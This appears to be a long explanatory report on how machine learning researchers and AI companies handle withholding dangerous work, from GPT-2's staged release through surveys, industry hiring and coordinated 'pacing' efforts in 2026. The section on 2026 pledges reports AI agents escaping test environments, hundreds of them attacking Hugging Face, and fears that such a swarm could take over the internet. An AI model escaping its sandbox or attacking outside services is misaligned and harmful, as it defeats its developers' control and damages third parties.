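The student in Munich was Connor Leahy, who later helped found EleutherAI. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had taught himself machine learning in his free time. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the copy, and Google's research cloud programme gave him the computing power without asking for a formal application. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, and in *Addendum* he invited people to try to persuade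 him.

People at OpenAI and elsewhere tried to persuade Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2, and in June he decided to keep it private. He had come to think that even if GPT-2 was harmless, the field needed a habit of caution before anyone built something dangerous. The episode resembles Pollack's complaint to Berg, except that Leahy and the people who persuaded him were strangers. His copy also performed worse than the original, so he gave up less by withholding it.

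The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had no experience with language models either. Google supplied their computing time too, which *OpenGPT-2* valued at about $50,000. They saved a good deal of work by adapting the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover's makers were releasing their own model in stages.

Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing their copy of GPT-2. They argued that models of this kind were the best available tool for countering machine-written text, and that keeping theirs secret would protect no one because so many other people could copy GPT-2. The belief that others could do the same work makes restraint harder as a field grows. They also say that they tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and failed. An answer might have led to a conversation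 like the one that changed Leahy's mind, or it might only have helped them improve their copy.

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2. Most did not release their copies, which was more cooperation than the first reactions had suggested, but not enough to prevent publication. Even if each of five groups had been 87% likely to hold back, there would have been an even chance that at least one published.

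OpenAI released the full model in November, after holding it back for almost nine months, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A rough equivalent had been public for the last two of those months. The critics could reasonably feel that they had been right about GPT-2. It is less clear whether they were right about staged release, because delaying a harmless model doesn't show how much a delay would help with a harmful one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some specialists still recommend staged release. It also describes how the company Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, in 2022, and how the weights leaked 12 days later. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest version of GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

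Gokaslan and Cohen faced no visible penalty for going ahead. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), they were by then doctoral students at Cornell and the University of Texas, and the text collection they had built for the project was getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month. If cohesion means that people who refuse a request have something to lose, the field showed no cohesion in support of OpenAI's request and rewarded the people who ignored it.

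### The NeurIPS impact statement

OpenAI could only make requests of other researchers, but NeurIPS could reject their papers. In 2020 it told authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Reviewers could also refer a paper to a team of ethics advisers. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) notes that the official guidance was limited. Authors whose work was too theoretical to have foreseeable uses could simply say so.

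*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. Some authors wrote only "Not applicable", while the statement in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper ran to 4,337 words. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, and the share depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject area | Papers opting out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
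| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

Three-quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement although authors were allowed to skip it, which is decent compliance with a new and rather vague rule. The contents were less impressive, with words for good effects appearing more often than words for bad ones (4.6 per statement against 3.6). Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors had a reason to play down harms. Describing a serious danger gave reviewers an argument for rejection and brought the author no benefit.

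The ethics review had little effect on what NeurIPS published. It led the conference to reject four papers, or about one in every 2,400 submissions.

Researchers disagreed about the broader impact requirement. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, received answers from 50 people, who were split over how the conference had framed the requirement and how much it mattered. Some were nonchalant about it and some found it a burden. The respondents were a small group of volunteers from a field of thousands, but the next year's organisers, who ran their own survey and consulted more widely, also found dissatisfaction and reported that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. In 2021 they replaced the separate section with a checklist whose items included whether authors had discussed any negative effects on society.

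NeurIPS has kept the checklist. By 2024 it rejected papers submitted without one and asked authors whether they had put safeguards in place before releasing a model with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer no and still have their paper accepted.

The rule shows that a conference can make thousands of people write a paragraph. It didn't require anyone to withhold anything, so the complaints and perfunctory answers are poor evidence of how authors would respond to a request to give up a publication.

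### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, spent two years discussing publication with researchers. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) then made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Researchers should report more about their work, including its motivation, its likely consequences and the computing power it used. They should also make it normal to discuss consequences.
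- Research leaders should review possible harms earlier in a project, and commend people who identify them.
- Conferences and journals should make such harms part of peer review, and set up a separate process for the riskiest papers.

The Partnership on AI did not call for withholding results in any of its six recommendations, although a separate review could in principle lead to that. It still warned that badly run reviews might cause resentment or restrict scientific inquiry, and that light reviews might give a false sense of security.

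Some researchers at the Partnership on AI's meetings thought that they should attend only to scientific progress and that its consequences were not their concern. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Many agreed on the aim but disagreed strongly about the means, especially about how much openness to give up. The Partnership concluded that there was no consensus. It contrasted the field with biosecurity and cybersecurity, which had developed their own procedures for publishing risky results, and attributed the difference to the field's rapid progress, which had left less time to develop such procedures.

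The white paper seems to have caused little change. Conferences did move in the direction it recommended, but NeurIPS had introduced its ethics review and announced its checklist before the paper came out. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, also adopted an ethics requirement. The proposal for a separate process for risky papers ran into a problem the Partnership itself had mentioned, which is that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review. The Partnership's next major guidance, in 2023, was for companies that release large models.

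### The boycott of a Nature journal

Researchers have organised quickly when they thought somebody was restricting access to their work. Machine learning papers are normally free to read, but in 2018 Springer Nature was preparing to launch *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which would charge readers. On 28 April Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, released a statement whose signatories promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it (Retraction Watch, *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning*, 2018).

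About 3,000 people had signed the boycott by 15 May, according to a *Science* report that Gary Price (2018) excerpted in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*. Most were academics, but the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP also found employees of Google, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM among them. The signatories objected to journals that charge either authors or readers. Dietterich said the purpose was to lower barriers for scientists with little money.

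In 2001, forty people connected with the journal *Machine Learning* had already signed a letter of resignation, as the blog Techdirt recalls. The journal's editors founded the free *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which became one of the field's leading journals. The 2018 boycott achieved less. The Next Web's *Here's why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* (2018) quotes the reply from *Nature Machine Intelligence* that it could coexist with free outlets. It opened in January 2019 as planned and has done well. In 2021 it published an article on the NeurIPS impact statement.

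The boycott of the new journal drew three thousand signatures in 17 days. This shows that the field can spread a message and rally people from rival companies behind it, but not that its members will make sacrifices for a norm. Few signatories needed the journal, since conferences and preprints already served them well. A boycott is also easier to keep up than secrecy, because a few defectors do it little harm.

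### What researchers said in surveys

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on withholding. In September and October 2019, when OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, the researchers invited 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML to take a survey, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of it.

In a survey, machine learning researchers were asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", taking its burden into account. The term meant a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion would include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change the outcome, for example by keeping part of the research unpublished. Twenty per cent strongly agreed that institutions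 should do this, and 39% somewhat agreed.

The 59% majority is larger than the reception of GPT-2 would suggest, but there are reasons to discount it. The survey offered no neutral option, so people with a faint preference had to pick a side or say they didn't know. Respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work in universities, and they may have been more interested in the subject. If only 40% of non-respondents would have agreed, the figure for the whole sample would be about 43%.

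Researchers who agree to discuss limits on publication may not accept any limits that are proposed. Keeping a result secret would also take more than the majority needed to pass a conference rule.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 84% of respondents thought authors must always share a general description of their methods, while only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Of the parts the survey covered, these had the most and least support for mandatory sharing, and OpenAI had published the first and withheld the second. This makes it less likely that critics were annoyed because OpenAI had broken a rule about sharing. Academics and company researchers gave similar answers, which is a small sign of cohesion between the two groups.

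The researchers surveyed objected much more strongly to weapons work. About 58% strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation took it up. Survey answers don't always lead to action, but in 2018 about 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which applied image recognition to American military operations. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in February 2025.

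Later surveys have found more worry about AI in general. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, with a response rate of about 15%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Researchers can believe that and still see no danger in their own next paper, so these answers are weak evidence of whether they would withhold it.

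### Too little cohesion, or cohesion around openness

One explanation is that machine learning is too loosely knit to agree on any limit. The Partnership's meetings and the split reactions to GPT-2 and the impact statement support this. Another is that the field is fairly cohesive, but around openness, and that nobody had persuaded its members that a particular publication was dangerous. The boycott supports this explanation, as does the Association for Computational Linguistics' decision to drop even its short ban on preprints.

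The second explanation fits the years from 2018 to 2021 better. Researchers who objected to GPT-2's release plan mostly disputed the danger, while those who thought a use of their work was plainly wrong, such as in weapons, organised against it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who wanted AI safety to have higher priority were also more likely to support review before publication, as one would expect if doubt about the danger were the obstacle. Nuclear physicists went through the same change between 1939 and 1940.

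But researchers' attachment to openness has limits. In March 2023 OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Many researchers complained, but they went on using the model, citing the report and applying for jobs at the company. The norm of openness could embarrass a publisher the field did not need, but it was too weak to change the conduct of a company that many of them depended on.

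Better evidence would come from a case in which most researchers accept that a result is dangerous. If they were merely unpersuaded before, they should then hold back. If the field lacks cohesion, some will publish anyway because they expect others to. AI work in biology offers a partial test. In 2024 more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The Arc Institute in California left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model it released in February 2025. These steps suggest that people who see a concrete danger will limit what they release. But these scientists work alongside biologists, who have had such norms since Asilomar, so the rest of machine learning might behave differently.

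A survey could separate the two explanations more easily. It would describe one specific result, such as a method that lets a small team match a withheld model, instead of asking about work with "some chance" of harm. It would then ask each respondent how dangerous the result was, whether they would publish it, and whether they thought others would. If the people who saw great danger said they would hold back, the task would be to convince the rest of the danger. If they said they would publish because somebody else was bound to, better evidence of the danger would not help much, and they would need some assurance that others would hold back too.

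## What changes when researchers move from universities to competing firms

A professor can largely decide for herself whether to publish a dangerous result, but a researcher at Google or OpenAI needs permission from an employer that is competing with a few other leading companies. The ability of machine learning as a field to hold back dangerous work therefore depends partly on how many of its researchers work for such companies and what their contracts let them say.

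### How far the movement has gone

In 2010, new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada split almost evenly between companies and universities. By 2022, more than three times as many went to companies as to universities. The counts below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The last column shows industry's share of the graduates who entered industry, academia or government.

| Year | To industry | To academia | Industry's share |
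|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 67% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

Papers such as *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) still often quote the 2020 figure of 70% for the share of new AI PhDs who go into industry. The share rose after 2020 but has since fallen, because universities hired nearly twice as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022 while companies hired about the same number. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain. But an academic job can be a temporary postdoc, so some of these people may have only delayed their move to industry. The Computing Research Association also found that industry's share of new PhDs in all computing subjects fell to 54.8% in 2024 but rose to 61.4% in 2025.

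Far fewer professors than new PhDs leave universities for industry. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a count of 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded companies. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* records 267 departures from computing faculties in 2025, only 20 of them to non-academic posts. Departments in the same survey hired 55 people from industry, mostly for posts outside the tenure track. The CRA figures cover all of computing, so they may hide a heavier loss in AI.

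*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, 2021) found that deep-learning researchers and those with more citations were the most likely to move from universities to companies. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) found that students at universities that lost professors in this way founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* reports that students did even worse when a professor kept a university post while working for a company, partly because the university could not then hire a replacement. These studies did not measure norms of caution, but a department that loses its best-known supervisors may also lose the people best placed to pass those norms on to newcomers.

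Companies now build nearly all the leading models, since few universities can afford the computing power. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, companies made 87, universities made one, and the rest came from collaborations and other organisations.

Firms now compete intensely for the people who build these models. In *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, Sternlicht (2025) described offers to new graduates in the high six figures and sometimes above a million dollars. That summer Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI, Google and Apple for a new laboratory, and The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher had accepted a package worth about $250 million over four years. In January 2026 several senior people at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, including two of its founders, returned to OpenAI, which they had left little more than a year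 before.

### The employer decides what to publish

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades using publication and employment records. After a lasting move to industry, researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year and filed more than six times as many patents. Some may have moved because they were tired of writing papers. Patents also aren't secret, because patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. Even so, the change shows that the researchers' work now serves the employer's property ahead of the field's common knowledge.

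*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) also finds that the share of papers with industry authors at five AI conferences has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021. It suggests that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020.

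The best-documented limits on publication are at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that the company had tightened its internal review of papers. Papers on generative AI that it considered strategic had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. The researchers said this was mainly to keep a competitive edge, and that the company had become reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than a rival's. DeepMind replied that it had changed its policies to preserve its teams' ability to publish, and did not present the delays as a safety measure.

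Other companies have cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding work. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in 2023 that competition was at the time a more important reason than safety for withholding the details of GPT-4, though he expected safety to matter more later. Mark Zuckerberg cited safety in July 2025 when he said Meta would have to be careful about which models it made freely available. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had grown hesitant to publish economic research that cast AI in a bad light, but OpenAI disputed this.

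Anthropic has given the clearest safety reason for not publishing. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. This is withholding by the definition used for the botulinum sequence and Fermi's carbon measurement. But the policy also keeps useful methods from Anthropic's competitors, so it does not show whether the company would put safety ahead of commercial interest if the two conflicted.

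### Secrecy without restraint

A company can withhold knowledge from its rivals without holding back dangerous work. It can keep its method secret, build the most capable system it can and sell access to millions of people. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. They also offered 45 of the models to customers through an API, an online service that other software can call.

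Commercial secrecy can reduce the risk of many more groups learning to build a capable model, because it delays them just as well as secrecy for safety does. It gives no protection against what the model itself might do, or what customers might do with it. Similarly, Breit's wartime committee kept American results from Germany while American physicists went on to build the bomb.

The motive for withholding results also affects which ones stay hidden. Someone protecting a product may hold back a warning that a widely used model is easy to misuse, while someone concerned with safety would publish it, perhaps after giving the developer time to fix the problem. One researcher told the Financial Times that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the company denied that it blocks such papers and said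 it routinely publishes them. If the researcher is right, commercial review can make the field less able to recognise a danger and so less likely to agree on restraint.

A commercial secret is worth keeping only while it gives an advantage. DeepMind's six-month publication embargo would be a short delay in most sciences, but freely available models trail the most advanced ones by only about four months, so competitors may often rediscover a method before the embargo ends.

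### What researchers at rival firms can tell one another

Robert Pollack heard about Berg's experiment early enough to object. Such warnings depend on informal exchange among researchers at different institutions, and confidentiality agreements end much of it. A researcher who would object to a training run at another company may not know that it is happening, and the friend who could tell her would be risking his job.

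The networks haven't disappeared, since industry-funded papers cite one another only about 2% more often than they cite other work. But the projects that matter most for restraint are the least visible in published papers.

Silence also makes it hard to know how many competitors share a worry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in September 2026 that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press but voice them in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. If he is right, each company may underestimate how willing the others are to slow down. Szilard's circle, by contrast, knew within three weeks which physicists in four countries would cooperate.

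### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

Coxon trained models at two rival companies in three years. Such careers are common in AI. All eight researchers who wrote Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had left the company by 2023, and several founded AI companies. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found that papers at AI conferences predict a move to a top technology firm better than a move to a university, so recruiters may be using papers to choose whom to hire.

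Former employees are not allowed to take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed. Suppose that 200 people at a company know a valuable method. Each year 10% of them leave, and a quarter of those join a competitor, which makes five people. If each of the five has a 20% chance of passing on the essential idea, the method has a 33% chance of staying secret for the year, even if nobody reveals it while working at the company.

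Companies have two main defences against departing researchers taking what they know to a competitor, and both are weak in California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters. Employers there cannot enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. They can sue over trade secrets, as xAI did in August 2025 when it accused a former engineer of taking confidential files before joining OpenAI, but proving that someone has used an idea from memory is much harder. British law gives employers more protection. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts barring them from working for a competitor for up to a year, which in AI is long enough for much of what they know to go out of date.

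Movement between firms could also help restraint. Halban and Weisskopf's friendship gave Szilard a route to Joliot's laboratory. Former colleagues are now spread across every frontier developer, and they could pass along a proposal to slow down. So far, though, the clearest effect of these ties has been to spread methods.

### The price of refusing

Scientists who accepted the recombinant DNA moratorium lost seven months of work on certain experiments, while a company researcher who refuses to take part in a project may lose their job. Akcigit and colleagues found that people who moved from university to industry earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within universities. The best-paid 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001.

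Much of the pay in AI companies comes as shares that employees receive in stages. If a researcher is due to receive $4 million in shares over four years and resigns after one, she gives up $3 million. Employees who stay also have a financial reason to oppose a pause that would let a competitor overtake the company, because their shares would lose value.

In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report.

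In 1940 Szilard wanted a fund to compensate young physicists who held back their papers. AI companies now pay such compensation on a much larger scale, but they pay it for keeping results from competitors, and nobody pays a researcher for leaving a dangerous experiment undone. High pay does make restraint easier in one way, since people who have already sold shares can afford to quit.

### Where a company can hold back more easily than a field

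A company can require internal review of every paper before publication, whereas a university has no department that does this. If 100 research teams each have a 1% chance of publishing something dangerous in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. If a company employs all 100 and its reviewers catch nine of every ten such papers, the chance falls to about 10%. DeepMind's authors must persuade several colleagues, any one of whom can stop a paper. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several people can publish. Reviewers could block papers over safety concerns as easily as over competitive ones.

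Companies can also hold back their own products. Around 2020 two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot and asked the company to release it. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives refused because it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google released its own chatbot four months later. In 2024 Google brought both men back in a deal that the Journal valued at about $2.7 billion. Google's refusal kept the first chatbot from the public, but the engineers could leave and build another, and Google soon became less cautious once its competitors' chatbots proved popular.

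Employees can also restrain a company. Google's staff helped to end its work on Project Maven, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help them pace the technology. Companies at the frontier depend on a small number of people whom competitors would gladly hire, so a collective threat to leave is hard to ignore. The strongest example of this power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many of them expected to sell shares at a much higher price, and they had overruled the directors responsible for overseeing him, which shows that employees can also stop others from slowing a company.

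### Resigning in protest

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety, and formed another group capable of frontier AI work. The unilateralist's curse implies that adding a group able to act on its own made it more likely that somebody would go ahead with a harmful project. Anthropic's defenders would answer that a more careful company at the frontier can improve how the others behave.

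Several people publicly resigned from AI companies in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that the world was in peril. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI went ahead with both the advertising and the agreement.

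Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. He had worked on pretraining, the large initial stage of building a model, so he was leaving the work he thought dangerous, whereas many earlier critics had come from safety teams. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and urged colleagues to demand different conditions, such as an agreement between companies on the pace of development or a temporary ban on some advances in capability. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which makes his warning more credible than one that cost him nothing.

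When an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI development, his posts drew an overnight audience of more than 100 million, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%, according to The National's *AI could kill us all* (2026). People had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who were staying endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

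It is harder to find anything the companies did because of him. Neither company had commented when the first reports appeared. Concern was also rising before he left. The day before he left, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Models from both companies had also broken out of their test environments that summer.

Resignations can also weaken the case for caution inside a company. If 30 people in a group of 100 are worried and ten of them quit, the group will have 23 worried people after the company hires ten replacements, 30% of whom are worried. The number falls further if recruiters prefer enthusiasts or worried candidates stop applying. Hubinger shares much of Coxon's fear and can still argue about the next training run with the people who decide on it.

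## Attempts by AI companies to slow down together in 2026

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the heads of the four biggest American AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). About five companies can train the next frontier model, so a few executives could in principle reach an agreement that thousands of research groups never could. By early December the companies had announced no shared limit on training, although two had held back some of their own work.

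### Pledges and pauses before September

In the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, even if no other company paused. It weakened this promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has said that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exception could apply in most situations where a pause would matter.

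In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to the antitrust researcher Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Anthropic argued that stopping alone would only change which company was in front. It wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with an agreement settling in advance what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge. The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That criticism is fair when the condition includes foreign companies, but rivals did learn from the pledge that one of them was willing to stop, which they could not have learned from its products.

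Appeals from outside the companies had achieved less. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no company paused. Amodei now says a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that asked the American government for help and committed no company to anything. Its signatories may have wanted different things. In a post that The Code archived, someone writing for Anthropic said the company's preferred version would slow the very best models but not developers who were catching up.

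That same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during a structured test. In response, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again after another escape, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

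OpenAI and Anthropic made these pauses without waiting for anyone else, so fear of rivals does not always prevent a company from stopping. But both were dealing with failures in their own systems and expected to resume within weeks. Berg's colleagues, by contrast, halted experiments that had not yet gone wrong.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

As recently as January, Amodei had thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because authoritarian states would carry on without restraint, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*. In September he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was speeding up AI research, and he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore proposed three steps:

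1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei stressed that "pacing" meant companies taking enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not halting training. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others watch the company but does not slow it down, and that every step that would slow it depends on someone else. Puel calls Anthropic's commitment the first time a laboratory had bound itself to act without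 coordination, though the company's original scaling policy had gone further.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, promised to admit evaluators too, and said that progress should be slower than it could be and that this would be well worth it. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the direction. Neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan, however, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. The companies had also discussed a new safety body in private, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

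President Trump rejected the idea of a joint slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He was willing to host a weaker agreement, and on 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court, and sets no limit on the pace of development. Meta and Nvidia signed even though Zuckerberg saw no need for a joint slowdown and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei and Altman about slowing down, which suggests that the accord required little of the companies.

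### What the companies did from October to December

Anthropic carried out its first step within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access like its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and they can publish their findings without approval (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (UA.News, *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*).

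Critics doubted this was enough. The security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the companies had not given evaluators the full access they had promised because they also had trade secrets to protect.

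In November the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and reported that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Outsiders can therefore estimate how fast a company is progressing if it gives them access, which matters for any agreement on pace. The estimate also shows that Anthropic's progress had sped up while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

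On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for 14 days in research to make later models more capable.

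Anthropic's delay was the closest any frontier developer came in 2026 to the moratorium of 1974, because the company stopped before something went wrong and did not make its decision depend on what rivals did. But outsiders cannot confirm the delay directly. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog found better evidence in the share prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, which mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something. Meanwhile, it released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

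Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a cap on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove its safeguards at one level before moving to the next, starting with whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. They suggested measuring a model's level by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next piece of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Altman and Brockman did not say what part governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

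Hassabis's support for a slower pace did not visibly change what Google released. The company released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals.

| Action in 2026 | Did it depend on rivals? | What outsiders could check | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
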